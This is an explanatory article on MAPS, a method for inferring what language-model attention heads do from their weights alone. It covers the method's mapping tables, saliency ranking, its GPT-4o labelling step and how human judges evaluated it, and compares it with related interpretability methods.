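# Amit Elhelo's open-ended discovery of attention head functions with MAPS

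## Reading an attention head's weights as a table of token pairs

MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS) is a method that uses a language model's weights to infer what its attention heads do, without running the model on any text. Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University introduced it in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They posted the paper in December 2024, revised it in June 2025 and published it that July at ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

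MAPS has two modes. In one, a researcher names an operation beforehand, such as turning a country into its capital, and measures how strongly each head performs it. In the other, which is open-ended, MAPS picks out the tokens that a head acts on most strongly and lists what the head turns them into. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then describes any pattern in the list or answers that there is none. Elhelo and Geva ran this on all 2,224 attention heads of two older models, GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B.

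### What a head reads and what it writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. The embedding matrix, E, has one row for each token, a vector of d numbers that represents the token inside the model. Each layer adds something to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) describes the running sum, called the residual stream, as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to, but that does no processing itself. At the end, the unembedding matrix, U, converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest scores mark the most likely next tokens.

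Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. When a model completes "The capital of France is", a head at "is" can attend to "France", read part of the residual stream there, transform it, and add the result to the stream at "is". If the result points towards "Paris", the score of "Paris" goes up.

Elhage and colleagues split this operation into two parts that one can study separately. Let X be the residual stream with one row for each token in the text, and H the number of heads in a layer. The query-key matrix, W_QK, decides where the head looks:

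A = softmax(X·W_QK·Xᵀ / √(d/H))

Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so a row of A gives the share of attention that one token pays to each of the others. (A model that reads from left to right also blocks attention to later tokens.) The value-output matrix, W_VO, decides what the head writes, given where it looks:

Y = A·X·W_VO

A only mixes positions, and W_VO only transforms vectors. Once the attention weights are fixed, a source token's contribution therefore depends on that token and not on which token attends to it. Elhage and colleagues found that this produces small bugs. Suppose a head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and raising the scores of "mind" and "bay". Because it raises both words in both cases, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

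### From the weights to the table

Now suppose that a head attends entirely to one earlier token, s, and that the residual stream there still holds only the token's embedding, e_s. The head's output is then e_s·W_VO. That output is a vector in the residual stream, and U turns any such vector into scores over the vocabulary, so e_s·W_VO·U gives the amount by which the head pushes each possible next token up or down. To get this for every source token at once, put the whole embedding matrix in place of the single row:

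M = E·W_VO·U

M is the mapping table, a square grid with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, the row for "France" holds about 50,000 numbers. If the number for "Paris" is among the highest, the head promotes "Paris" when it reads "France". One row is weak evidence, since the head might promote "Paris" whatever it reads. If "Cairo" also ranks near the top of the row for "Egypt", and other countries follow the same pattern, the head appears to map countries to capitals. The column for "Paris" contains the score that each source token gives it. A head that copies what it reads has its large numbers along the diagonal, and strongly negative entries mean that the head suppresses a token.

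Elhage and colleagues worked this out for toy attention-only models with one or two layers. In a one-layer model the assumption about the embedding is nearly harmless, because no earlier layer has added anything to the residual stream. They could read real behaviour off the tables, and by their measure 10 of the 12 heads in one such model did substantial copying. They also recognised that the tables' size was a problem, and described the result as "a giant pile of cards". With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single head's table has about 2.5 billion entries.

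Real models have many layers, and by the middle layers the stream at "France" contains a lot besides the embedding of "France". Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) nevertheless extended the approach to full transformers, mostly GPT-2 medium, in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. They justified this by pointing to earlier work that had multiplied the stream at intermediate layers by the embedding matrix and got sensible words. If the stream can be read in terms of the vocabulary at every layer, any vector in it can be rewritten as a weighted mixture of tokens, and W_VO maps one mixture to another.

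Their algebra needs a matrix that undoes the embedding. In practice they used the transpose of the embedding matrix because the pseudo-inverse, though more correct, gave short lists of top tokens that represented the original vector badly. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the same matrix appears on both sides of W_VO. For models with two different matrices, Elhage and colleagues had suggested putting the embedding matrix E on the left and the unembedding matrix U on the right. Elhelo and Geva adopted this version.

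So M is exact only for an idealised head, and E and U fit best in different layers. In the first layers the stream is still close to the embeddings, which suits E, but the head's output passes through many more layers before U is applied. In the last layers the output is close to the point where U is applied, but the stream has moved away from the embeddings. The formula also leaves out bias terms and layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it. Elhelo and Geva tested how much these simplifications matter by comparing the tables with what heads output when the model runs.

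### How researchers labelled heads before

In most earlier work, researchers ran the model on chosen sentences, recorded which tokens a head attended to or what it wrote, and sometimes switched the head off to see what stopped working. Much of this work studied heads within a single circuit, a set of components that together carry out one task. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small works out which of two people a sentence should name next. Some of its heads copy names from earlier in the text, and others suppress them. Researchers also multiplied head weights out into the vocabulary, but, according to Elhelo and Geva, mostly to confirm a function that another method had already suggested. One study had followed a single relation across every head of several models.

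An earlier open-ended search used activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer on the joined outputs of its twelve heads, so each feature divides into twelve slices, one per head. A head's share of a feature is the length of its slice relative to the total length of all twelve. For every head, they took the ten features with the highest shares and manually inspected the passages of text that activated each one most.

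They found mostly syntactic features in the early layers, such as single tokens and common word pairs, and more abstract ones in the middle layers. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, with several unrelated functions each. This survey is the work most similar to open-ended MAPS because nobody had to guess those functions in advance, but it required twelve trained autoencoders, a supply of text, and people to read through as many as 1,440 features. About 80% of the features in the samples they checked were interpretable.

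### The case for using weights instead

Elhelo and Geva give three reasons for leaving the activations alone.

Heads do different things on different inputs, so a researcher who picks the inputs may see only one of a head's functions. Later work by Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) supports this. *HeadVis* re-examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier research had studied for its part in tracking the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the same head also linked the two parts of years that the tokenizer splits (from "776" back to "1" in 1776) and the pieces of long words. Luger and colleagues found this by running the model on a broad range of text, so their result is evidence against relying on narrow prompts, but not against activation-based surveys that use varied inputs.

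The next complaint is that covering a wide range of inputs takes a lot of compute. To be sure of catching everything a head does, one might have to run the model over its whole training corpus, which outsiders often can't get. Dar and colleagues had made much the same argument, adding that conclusions from one set of inputs may not hold for others. The complaint seems right for large models, but the survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small shows that the amount of compute is manageable for that model.

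The last reason is that the examples that activate a head can be misleading. Another head in the *HeadVis* study attended mostly between names of places, people and teams. It tended to link names that don't belong together, though the obvious guess from its examples was the opposite. Luger and colleagues generated 185 test sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of which was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In another passage, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to a stray "a" because an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the stream at that position.

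That example is at least as awkward for MAPS as for activation-based reading. The row for "a" in a mapping table comes from the embedding of "a", which contains nothing about Zambia. The odd-one-out behaviour also lies in W_QK, which determines where the head attends, while MAPS reads only W_VO. Luger and colleagues describe another head that matches rhymes. It attends from the end of one line of verse back to the line break after a rhyming word, then copies what it finds there. Because the rhyme matching happens in the attention step, the head's mapping table would presumably show copying and nothing about rhyme. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge this gap and say that W_QK deserves study too.

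Elhelo also studies models by running them. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (June 2026), Elhelo, Globerson and Geva ran models with selected heads and neurons switched off, and learned which ones to switch off for each fact and each way of asking about it. They found that the same fact depended on different components in different question formats. In one 7-billion-parameter model tested on countries' official languages, removing the components tied to one format cut accuracy on that format by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on other formats and other facts by at most 8%. They conclude that editing or erasing a fact in one format may leave it intact in another, and that a test in a single format gives a partial view of what a model knows.

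A row in a head's mapping table that leads from "France" to "Paris" is evidence that the head can supply the capital, but it doesn't show which phrasings of the question make the model use that head.

### Two ways to use the table

M has 2.5 billion entries, too many for a person to read, so what one finds depends on which part of M one looks at. Trying every possible set of rows is also impossible, because a vocabulary of GPT-2's size has 2^50,000 of them.

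A predefined relation is a list of token pairs that the researcher chooses in advance, such as France and Paris or Egypt and Cairo. A head's relation score is the share of pairs whose target is among the top-scoring tokens in the source's row. Elhelo and Geva wrote such lists for 20 relations, including antonyms, past tenses, first letters and translation into French, and scored every head in six models.

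This method is good for finding all the heads that implement a known relation, but it can't find heads that do anything else. The score depends only on whether the listed target tokens rank near the top of the rows for their listed source tokens. A head that consistently maps currencies to the countries that use them might not score well on any of the 20 lists, and the results would then not distinguish it from a head that does nothing intelligible. Adding a twenty-first relation would help only if someone had already thought of currencies. Elhelo and Geva call this the main limitation of the approach.

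The open-ended mode starts from the head. It ranks the whole vocabulary by saliency score, a measure of how strongly W_VO acts on each token's embedding, and reads only the top-ranked rows. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) later used weights to link tokens to heads in a different way. It projects each token's unembedding vector onto the subspace that a head's weights span and keeps the tokens with the longest projections. This gives a list of tokens associated with the head, whereas MAPS pairs input tokens with output tokens, both of which are needed to describe what a head does.

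## How the pipeline selects token mappings and describes them

The obvious way to read a mapping table is to look at its largest entries. Dar and colleagues did this for some hand-picked heads among the 384 in GPT-2 medium, printing the 50 highest-scoring token pairs for each. Many of the lists make sense at a glance. One head's pairs link "Marie" and "Anne" with "women", "actresses" and "heroine", and another's link Mumbai, Chennai and Bangalore with one another and with India. For some heads they left out every pair that joins a token to itself, presumably because these copying pairs would otherwise have crowded out the others.

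Elhelo and Geva find two faults in this way of choosing mappings. The first is that tokens can rank at the top of the table just because their embeddings are long. An entry of M is e_s·W_VO·u_t, where e_s is the source token's embedding and u_t is the target token's column in U. Making e_s ten times longer makes every entry in that token's row ten times larger without changing their order.

The second fault is that the top entries may come from a few source tokens, or even from a single row. The list then describes only what the head does with those tokens.

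A single token can dominate a list. In Dar and colleagues' list for head 4 in layer 19, 45 of the 50 pairs join the token "Whilst" to words such as "realise", "organisation", "colour" and "aluminium". They categorized this head as British spelling, which seems right, so such a list can still be useful. But it gives little idea of what the head does with other words.

It is also unclear which token in each pair is the source and which is the target. In a later version of the paper, Dar and colleagues explain that the source comes first only if one transposes the table before listing its entries. If "Whilst" is the source, a single row fills nine-tenths of the list, as Elhelo and Geva fear. If it is the target, a single column does, and the head promotes "Whilst" in response to any of 45 tokens, nearly all of them British spellings.

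### The saliency score

Elhelo and Geva choose the source tokens first and look up their targets afterwards. To choose the sources, they measure how much the head's value-output matrix stretches or shrinks each token's embedding:

σ_t = ‖e_t·W_VO‖ / ‖e_t‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. W_VO doubles the length of a token's vector if the token's saliency score is 2, and shrinks it to almost nothing if the score is near zero.

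An invented example with two numbers per vector shows the difference this makes. Take two source tokens, "week" and "the", and two target tokens, "month" and "of":

- e_week = (1, 0) and e_the = (0, 10)
- W_VO = [[0, 2], [0.5, 0]]
- the columns of U are (0, 1) for "month" and (1, 0) for "of"

Multiplying by W_VO turns "week" into (0, 2) and "the" into (5, 0). Multiplying those by U gives the scores in the mapping table.

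| Source | Score for "month" | Score for "of" | Length before | Length after | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| week | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| the | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

The largest entry in the table is 5, for the→of, but only because the vector for "the" started out ten times longer than the vector for "week". The head halves the length of "the" and doubles the length of "week". Ranking tokens by saliency therefore puts "week" first, and the highest score in its row gives week→month.

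Dividing by the length is partly justified because, with layer normalisation, an embedding that is ten times longer doesn't give a token ten times the influence when the model runs. But in the example, the head does map "the" to "of", if weakly, and keeping only the most salient token leaves that mapping out. Since "the" is far more common than "week" in ordinary text, the omitted mapping could affect more predictions than the one that is kept.

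The score also measures the length of the vector the head writes, not whether the vocabulary can express it. A head could turn a token into a long vector that later layers use but that projects only weakly onto the vocabulary through U. That token would rank as highly salient even though its top targets would mean little.

The two ways of choosing mappings give almost completely different results. Elhelo and Geva compared them across the heads of GPT-2 xl using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.01, which would mean about three mappings in common if both sets held 150. The choice therefore matters a great deal, but this comparison doesn't show that saliency is better. Elhelo and Geva report no test of whether people or GPT-4o can identify a head's function more reliably from one list than from the other.

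How well a few top tokens represent a head also depends on how unevenly the saliency scores are spread. Elhelo and Geva calculated their skewness over the whole vocabulary for every head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. High skewness means a head acts much more strongly on a small set of tokens than on the rest. In both models, skewness rises and then falls sharply within the early layers, then stays roughly level. They take this to mean that early heads act noticeably on fewer inputs than later ones. For a later head, tokens ranked just below the cutoff may therefore be nearly as salient as those selected.

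### From thirty tokens to a sentence

The pipeline has three steps, which Elhelo and Geva apply to each head separately:

1. Compute the saliency score of every token in the vocabulary and keep the 30 highest.
2. For each of those 30 tokens, take the five targets with the highest scores in its row of M.
3. Give the resulting list of salient mappings to GPT-4o and ask it for a pattern.

Each head thus yields 150 token pairs. Finding them takes little compute, because the saliency scores require only E·W_VO and the second step requires only 30 rows of the table. For GPT-2, those rows contain about 1.5 million entries, compared with 2.5 billion in the full table. A single GPU was enough for both models.

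The 150 token pairs usually contain fewer than 150 distinct word pairs. GPT-2 has four tokens for "water", capitalized or not and with or without a leading space, so one word can take up most of a token's five target slots. Source tokens repeat in the same way. Elhelo and Geva list 11 salient tokens for a Pythia head that maps shorter periods of time to longer ones, and nine of them are forms of "week" or "month".

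In the second step, saliency removes the advantage of a long source embedding, but within a row, a target with a long unembedding vector still tends to get a higher score. This is defensible, since the model's own predictions favour such tokens in the same way. Elhelo and Geva scaled the unembedding vectors to equal length in a separate analysis of how many different tokens each head tends to output, but they describe no such scaling for the pipeline.

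Another setting, how the embeddings are prepared, is harder to pin down. When Elhelo and Geva score predefined relations, for most heads they first pass each embedding through the model's first MLP layer, a small network that processes every position separately, and the normalisation that precedes it. The idea is that heads in later layers receive a stream to which this MLP has already added something. The step needs only the token itself, so it still involves no text. They skip it for heads in the first layer, which act before the MLP, and for Llama-3.1 70B, where leaving it out gave better results.

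They describe this step under predefined relations and don't say whether the open-ended runs included it. Including it would change both the rows of M and e_t in the saliency formula, so it might change which 30 tokens are given to GPT-4o. Anyone repeating the open-ended runs would have to check the released code.

#### The prompt and the reply rule

Elhelo and Geva's prompt lists the 30 salient tokens as "input strings", followed by the mappings, one line per token with its five targets. They instruct GPT-4o to look for patterns of meaning and of spelling, and give an example of each: "water", "ice" and "freeze" all relate to water, and a mapping from "fire" to "f" goes from a word to its first letter. GPT-4o has to reply with its reasoning, then one sentence about the inputs, then one about the clearest pattern in the mappings. If there is no clear pattern, it should write only the word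 "Unclear".

The prompt gives GPT-4o no scores, so its description can't reflect whether the fifth target scored almost as high as the first or far below it, or whether the last salient token was nearly as salient as the first. The prompt also sets no minimum for how many of the 30 lines a pattern has to fit, so a description might cover nearly all of them or only a noticeable third.

GPT-4o didn't always keep to the one-word answer, and sometimes explained at length that it could see no clear pattern. Elhelo and Geva therefore counted a head as having no detected pattern whenever the reply contained the letters "clear". This rule catches "Unclear" and "no clear pattern", but it would also catch "the inputs are clearly place names" or any description containing the word "nuclear". They acknowledge that it overstates the number of heads without a pattern. GPT-4o therefore described patterns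 in slightly more heads than were counted, though its descriptions aren't necessarily correct.

For some heads, GPT-4o stopped partway through its reply. Elhelo and Geva suspect that some tokens in the lists were processed as GPT-4o's own control markers. They repeated those queries with different random seeds until they got a full answer. They suggest comparing several answers for the same head as a future check on GPT-4o's confidence, but their pipeline doesn't do this. In several mappings the salient token was an unreadable character, and GPT-4o can make little use of those lines.

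#### Suppression

The pipeline covers only tokens that a head promotes. Elhelo and Geva note in a footnote that it could be extended to suppression. In their work on predefined relations, they tested for suppression by ranking the entries of each row from the most negative up. The results suggest that the open-ended pipeline misses a good deal of what heads do. Across the models they studied, 20% to 36% of the heads that implement any of the predefined relations suppress at least one. In GPT-2 xl, 71 heads copy names and 23 suppress them, while 60 promote the capital of a country and 19 suppress it.

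The second step can miss suppression. If every sign in the W_VO of the worked example were reversed, the head would suppress "month" after "week". The length of a vector doesn't depend on its sign, so "week" would still have a saliency score of 2 and come first. But its row would hold −2 for "month" and 0 for "of", making "of" the top target. The list would show week→of, and GPT-4o couldn't tell from that what the head does. It could therefore label a head that only suppresses tokens "Unclear", or describe whatever tokens were left at the top.

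### Other ways to read a head's weights

Saliency gives each token one number per head, and so it can't separate two functions that the head performs. A singular value decomposition can sometimes do this because it splits the matrix itself:

W_VO = s₁·a₁ᵀ·b₁ + s₂·a₂ᵀ·b₂ + …

Each term has a direction a that the head reads from, a direction b that it writes to, and a strength s. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, as are the writing directions. There are at most d/H terms, which is 64 in GPT-2 xl. The worked example has two terms: one reads the direction of "week" and writes the direction of "month" with strength 2, and the other reads "the" and writes "of" with strength 0.5. The decomposition finds both of the head's functions, while a saliency ranking cut off after one token finds only the first.

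The square of a token's saliency score is a sum over the head's reading directions, where each term is the direction's squared strength multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle between that direction and the token's embedding. The top 30 tokens are therefore mostly those close to the head's strongest reading directions. If a head has one strong function and one weak one, the tokens for the weak one may never appear. If the two are about equally strong, their tokens appear in a single list, and GPT-4o has to identify both patterns and describe them in one sentence. If most heads are polysemantic, as Kissane and colleagues estimated for GPT-2 small, situations like these are the usual ones.

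In 2022, Millidge and Black used a language model to label singular vectors of attention heads and MLP layers from the vocabulary tokens each vector points towards. Elhelo and Geva object that this leaves out the mapping from inputs to outputs. In the example, "month" would top the list for the first writing direction, but the list wouldn't show that "week" triggers it.

The objection is a good one, and there is a further reason for it. Reversing the signs of both a and b leaves their product unchanged, so the writing direction alone doesn't show whether the head promotes or suppresses the tokens at the top of its list. That also depends on the reading direction. But the objection applies to labelling only one side, not to the decomposition, which supplies a reading direction for every writing direction. A researcher can label both and report them as a pair.

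Later work has taken the decomposition further. *Beyond Components* splits the heads and MLP layers of language models into singular directions and describes independent computations that overlap within a single head. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. Its method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), decomposes the value-output matrix of each head in CLIP's image encoder and describes the singular vectors in words. Like MAPS, it requires neither training nor running the model on data.

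Gentile and colleagues describe each singular vector as a weighted sum of a few concepts, because they found that the simplest method, listing the concepts closest to the vector, often misses part of its meaning. For example, if the pool of concepts has no entry for "a red apple", a vector with that meaning may be labeled only "apple" or "red". Their algorithm adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for what is still unexplained, with a bonus for concepts similar to those already chosen. With five concepts per vector, the description of the strongest vector of one head in CLIP includes "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors" and "scarlet reds". The description of another head's strongest vector includes "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

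This is more detailed than giving one description per head. Gentile and colleagues describe a head that deals with colours, in which one vector specialises in green. They can also strengthen or weaken single vectors, for instance to make CLIP less sensitive to misleading cues in an image.

The bonus for similar concepts makes explanations easier to read, but it may also make a vector look tidier than it is. The method also relies on CLIP's text encoder, which can place any phrase in the same space as the head's output, whereas a language model's unembedding matrix offers only single tokens. If two singular values are equal, the decomposition can mix their directions in any proportion, and if they are close, small changes in the weights can also mix them. Singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, but training doesn't require a head's functions to be. A salient token, by contrast,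 is at least an actual input to the model, and its row in M shows the combined effect of all the directions.

The projection-kernel method ignores the strengths of the directions a head uses and treats them all as equally important. Before projecting the unembedding vectors, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* subtracts their average and scales each one to length one. In the worked example, W_VO uses both dimensions, so every token would score 1 and the method couldn't rank them. In GPT-2 small, a head's subspace has 64 of the 768 dimensions, so token scores can differ widely.

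Ignoring strength prevents one dominant direction from determining the whole list, so a weaker function is more likely to appear. But a direction the head hardly uses counts as much as its main one. The method also treats the query, key, value and output weights separately. It can therefore list tokens associated with where a head attends, but for the head in the example, "week" and "month" could both appear with nothing to show that one leads to the other.

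## The functions it found and how often human judges agreed

GPT-4o described a pattern for about 1,380 (62%) of the 2,224 heads. In both models, the share was 60% to 96% per layer in the middle and upper layers, and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers.

Elhelo and Geva take the low rate in early layers as a sign that the vocabulary describes early heads poorly. They had also found predefined relations mostly in the middle and upper layers. U is a poor fit for what early heads write, just as E is a poor fit for what heads in the last layers read, so the low rate doesn't mean that early heads do little. GPT-4o answers "Unclear" both when a head has no simple function and when it has one that the mapping table can't express.

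Elhelo and Geva sorted 107 of the heads that had patterns into three types. They classed 38% as semantic (such as mapping a period of time to a longer one), 36% as algorithmic (such as capitalizing a word, water→Water), and 26% as linguistic (such as completing a fragment of a word). The semantic and algorithmic groups differ by only about three heads, so their order means little.

### Five heads and their mappings

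The paper prints part of the list for several heads along with GPT-4o's description. In the names of heads, the first number is the layer and the second is the head within it. These are some of the rows for three of them:

| Head | Salient token | Top five targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 15.3 | Roosevelt | 1943, 1941, 1936, 1940, 1930 |
| Pythia 15.3 | afka | 1908, 1912, 1916, 1903, 1911 |
| Pythia 15.3 | Confederate | 1863, 1864, 1861, 1862, 1870 |
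| Pythia 15.3 | lantern | 1870, 1880, 1930, Depression, railroad |
| Pythia 22.13 | psori | skin, Skin, skin, dermat, skins |
| Pythia 22.13 | ACL | knee, knees, thigh, Hip, ankle |
| Pythia 22.13 | scalp | brain, Brain, brain, brains, scalp |
| GPT-2 xl 26.2 | Klingon | starship, Starfleet, Klingon, Trek, Starship |
| GPT-2 xl 26.2 | Skyrim | Skyrim, Magicka, Bethesda, Elven, Hearth |

Head 15.3 links historical figures to years. GPT-4o described its inputs as names of historical figures, along with years and terms for historical events, and its outputs as years or terms relevant to each. This description fits Roosevelt, the Confederacy and Kafka (the token "afka"), but not "lantern", which is neither a person nor an event. The head may do something a little broader, linking words to the eras they suggest, though not always precisely. The token "taire", perhaps the end of "Voltaire", leads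 mostly to years between 1800 and 1850, although Voltaire died in 1778.

For head 22.13, GPT-4o wrote that medical and anatomical terms map to related terminology, such as conditions, body parts or broader medical categories. The printed rows support a more exact description, that the head maps a medical term to the part of the body or the field of medicine it belongs to. "Psori", the start of "psoriasis", leads to skin, "ACL" (a ligament) to the knee, and "echocardiography" to the heart. None of the targets in those rows is a condition.

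Head 26.2 of GPT-2 xl maps science fiction and fantasy words to related words. It partly separates the fictional worlds, mapping "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Skywalker", and "Klingon" to "Starfleet" and "Trek", but it maps "galaxy" to both "starship" and "droid". Calling this a function is a stretch, at least in the sense that country to capital is one, because a country has one capital, while here words on a topic promote many others on the same topic, often including themselves. This could still help a model, because a text that has mentioned Jedi is more likely to mention lightsabers.

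The remaining two examples are both in layer 16 of Pythia. Head 16.1 maps truncated words to full or related ones. Elhelo and Geva call this kind of function completion and illustrate it with inhib→inhibition and resil→resilience. The model can't finish words in quite this way when it writes, because putting "inhibition" straight after "inhib" would give "inhibinhibition". It needs a token such as "ition" instead. The mapping might help later in a text, when a related word comes next, or help later layers identify which word the fragment belongs to.

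Head 16.11 maps periods of time to longer ones.

### Longer periods and the next item in a series

Elhelo and Geva call the extension of time periods novel, and give day→month, month→year and year→decade as examples. It is also a good example of why the open-ended mode is useful, because the closest of their 20 predefined relations maps a year to the next, such as 1728 to 1729, and a head that maps weeks to months could score zero on it.

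The function does resemble one that Gould, Ong and colleagues had already described in *Successor Heads* (2023). Successor heads take an item in an ordered series and promote the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". They tested eight series: numbers, number words, ordinals, days, months, letters, and the short forms of days and months. A head counts as a successor head if, for more than half of all the tokens, it scores the correct successor above every other member of that token's series. Gould, Ong and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

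Head 16.11 seems to map a unit of time to a longer one, though not always the next one up. "Week", "month" and "year" belong to none of the eight series. If units of time were added as a ninth, ordered by length, day→month would be a mistake because it skips the week.

How successor heads work also makes it doubtful that they would turn "week" into "month". Gould and colleagues found that the heads rely partly on a feature for the last digit of a token's position in its series. The tokens "2", "32", "February" and "second" share one such feature, which leads the successor head to promote items whose position ends in 3. In an informal test, they also isolated the numerical part of the representation of "week" and got 7, which is the number of days in a week and is unrelated to its place between the day and the month.

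Their work also shows that a one-sentence description of a head, such as "maps items to their successors", can be correct and still omit much of what the head does. They took the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, ran the model on 128 random passages from a large collection of text, and looked at the predictions the head improved. Succession accounted for 38% of the total improvement. The same head also completed acronyms, helping the model begin the abbreviation of "Microsoft Test Manager" with "MT".

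### How broad a head's function is

Elhelo and Geva also measured how global or specific each head is, and this analysis doesn't involve GPT-4o. For inputs they used the skewness of the saliency scores, and for outputs a measure called output space size:

output space size = number of different top targets / number of tokens in the vocabulary

To find the top targets, they scaled the unembedding vectors to equal length, then took the highest-scoring token in each row of the mapping table. A head that maps words to their first letters would have a very small output space, while one that capitalizes words would have a large one, since nearly every word has its own capitalized form.

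Elhelo and Geva compared the real heads with two hypothetical ones, one that maps the whole vocabulary to a single token and one that can output any capitalized token starting with a space (25% of the vocabulary in GPT-2 xl and 16% in Pythia). The output space of the real heads generally shrinks with depth, then grows slightly in the final layers. Since the skewness results suggest that deeper heads also act on more inputs, Elhelo and Geva propose that these heads map many inputs to a small set of outputs.

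The words "global" and "specific" are confusing here because Elhelo and Geva use the same head, which maps every token to the end-of-sequence marker, as an example of both. Its function is global because it maps all inputs the same way, but the head is "specific" when they measure outputs because it has only one. It is easier to consider inputs and outputs separately. Capitalization has many inputs and many outputs, first letters have many inputs and few outputs, and country to capital has few of either.

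Even so, a head for capitals might not have a small output space. Every row of the table has a highest entry, including the row for "sandwich". That entry counts as much as the one for "France", even if the head reduces the vector for "sandwich" to almost nothing. A head with a narrow function could therefore have a large output space made up mostly of tokens it barely promotes. Weighting each row by its saliency score would fix this.

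### What the judges were asked

To check GPT-4o's descriptions, Elhelo and Geva recruited five graduate students fluent in English. The students judged a random sample of 272 heads, 138 from Pythia and 134 from GPT-2 xl. For each head, they received GPT-4o's description and the 30 salient tokens with their targets.

In the first question, judges said whether GPT-4o had correctly recognized that there was a pattern, or that there was none. If the judge saw a pattern and GPT-4o had described one, the judge then rated the description as correct and accurate, correct but too general or too specific, partially correct, or poor. In the third question, judges classified the pattern as semantic, language, general or "unnatural", meaning a regularity with no recognizable use in processing language.

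Judges could count a pattern only if it was apparent in at least 20 of the 30 mappings. The step from input to output also had to be clear, or the targets had to be closely related, as when every token maps to a number. Similarity among the salient tokens alone wasn't enough.

This rule is stricter than GPT-4o's instructions, which set no minimum. If a head has two functions that take up 15 rows each, a judge should answer that it has no observable pattern, and GPT-4o's correct description of either one would count as an error. The rule can also be lenient because it counts tokens, so a head could reach 20 mappings with far fewer than 20 different words. In the printed rows for head 15.3, for example, three of the twelve salient tokens refer to Roosevelt and two to Napoleon.

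### How often GPT-4o was right

GPT-4o agreed with the human judges about whether a pattern was present in 80% of cases. In 87% of the disagreements, it described a pattern that the judge couldn't see. It described a pattern for 95% of the heads where judges did see one, and the judges rated under 2% of descriptions "poor".

These percentages give approximate counts. An error rate of 20% in 272 heads means 54 or 55 errors. If 87% of those were invented patterns, GPT-4o invented 47 or 48 patterns and missed 7. Those 7 are the 5% of observable patterns for which it gave no description, so there were about 140 observable patterns.

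| Estimated number of heads | GPT-4o described a pattern | GPT-4o reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge saw a pattern | 133 | 7 |
| Judge saw no pattern | 47 | 85 |

These estimates come from rounded figures and assume one verdict per head. Given the rounding, between 128 and 155 heads, or 47% to 57% of the sample, had a pattern that a judge could see.

GPT-4o described a pattern for about 180 of the 272 heads, but the judge saw no pattern in about 47 of those, or 26% (between 24% and 28% allowing for rounding). In the full run, GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of heads. If the same share holds there, roughly 46% of heads have a described pattern that a judge would also see.

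The 80% figure is less impressive given these counts, because a model that claimed to see a pattern in every head would have been right about half the time. GPT-4o did much better than that and rarely overlooked a pattern, but when there was none, it described one anyway in over a third of cases (47 of 132). Its "unclear" answers are therefore fairly dependable, but its descriptions are suggestions that someone should check against the list.

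The low share of "poor" descriptions doesn't change this, because judges rated a description only when they had seen a pattern themselves. Invented descriptions were therefore never rated. Some of the patterns the judges did see were unnatural. Elhelo and Geva report that unnatural patterns and inaccurate descriptions were both more common in the lower layers, which also had fewer patterns.

All of these figures probably overstate how well GPT-4o did, because the judges could see its answer. Their instructions were to look for patterns first and then compare, but a pattern is easier to see after reading a plausible description of it. A judge who had just read that there was no pattern may also have looked less hard for one. Elhelo and Geva report no measure of agreement between judges, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed about the same list. A stricter test would have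 judges write down what they see before reading GPT-4o's answer.

### Reducing invented patterns

Elhelo and Geva leave improvements, including comparing several answers for each head, to future work. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the pipeline with a model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, although current models are far more capable.

In the closest experiment, a newer model read weights directly. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained three small transformers to predict text one character at a time, one each on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters and English. He removed the embedding and unembedding matrices and gave the remaining weights to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. Claude could do any calculation on the weights but couldn't run the network. He asked it to find the heads that copy repeated text and to name the language of the training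 data.

Claude did well at identifying copying heads. Each network had one strong copying head, as measured by running the full network, and Claude named it in all 15 runs. In every run, all the heads it named had higher measured copying scores than the heads it left out, though for the Python and English networks it usually named a few weak ones as well. It used both the value-output matrices and the query-key matrices, which MAPS ignores. But its task was easier than open-ended discovery, because it was looking for a known type of head in networks with only 24 heads each.

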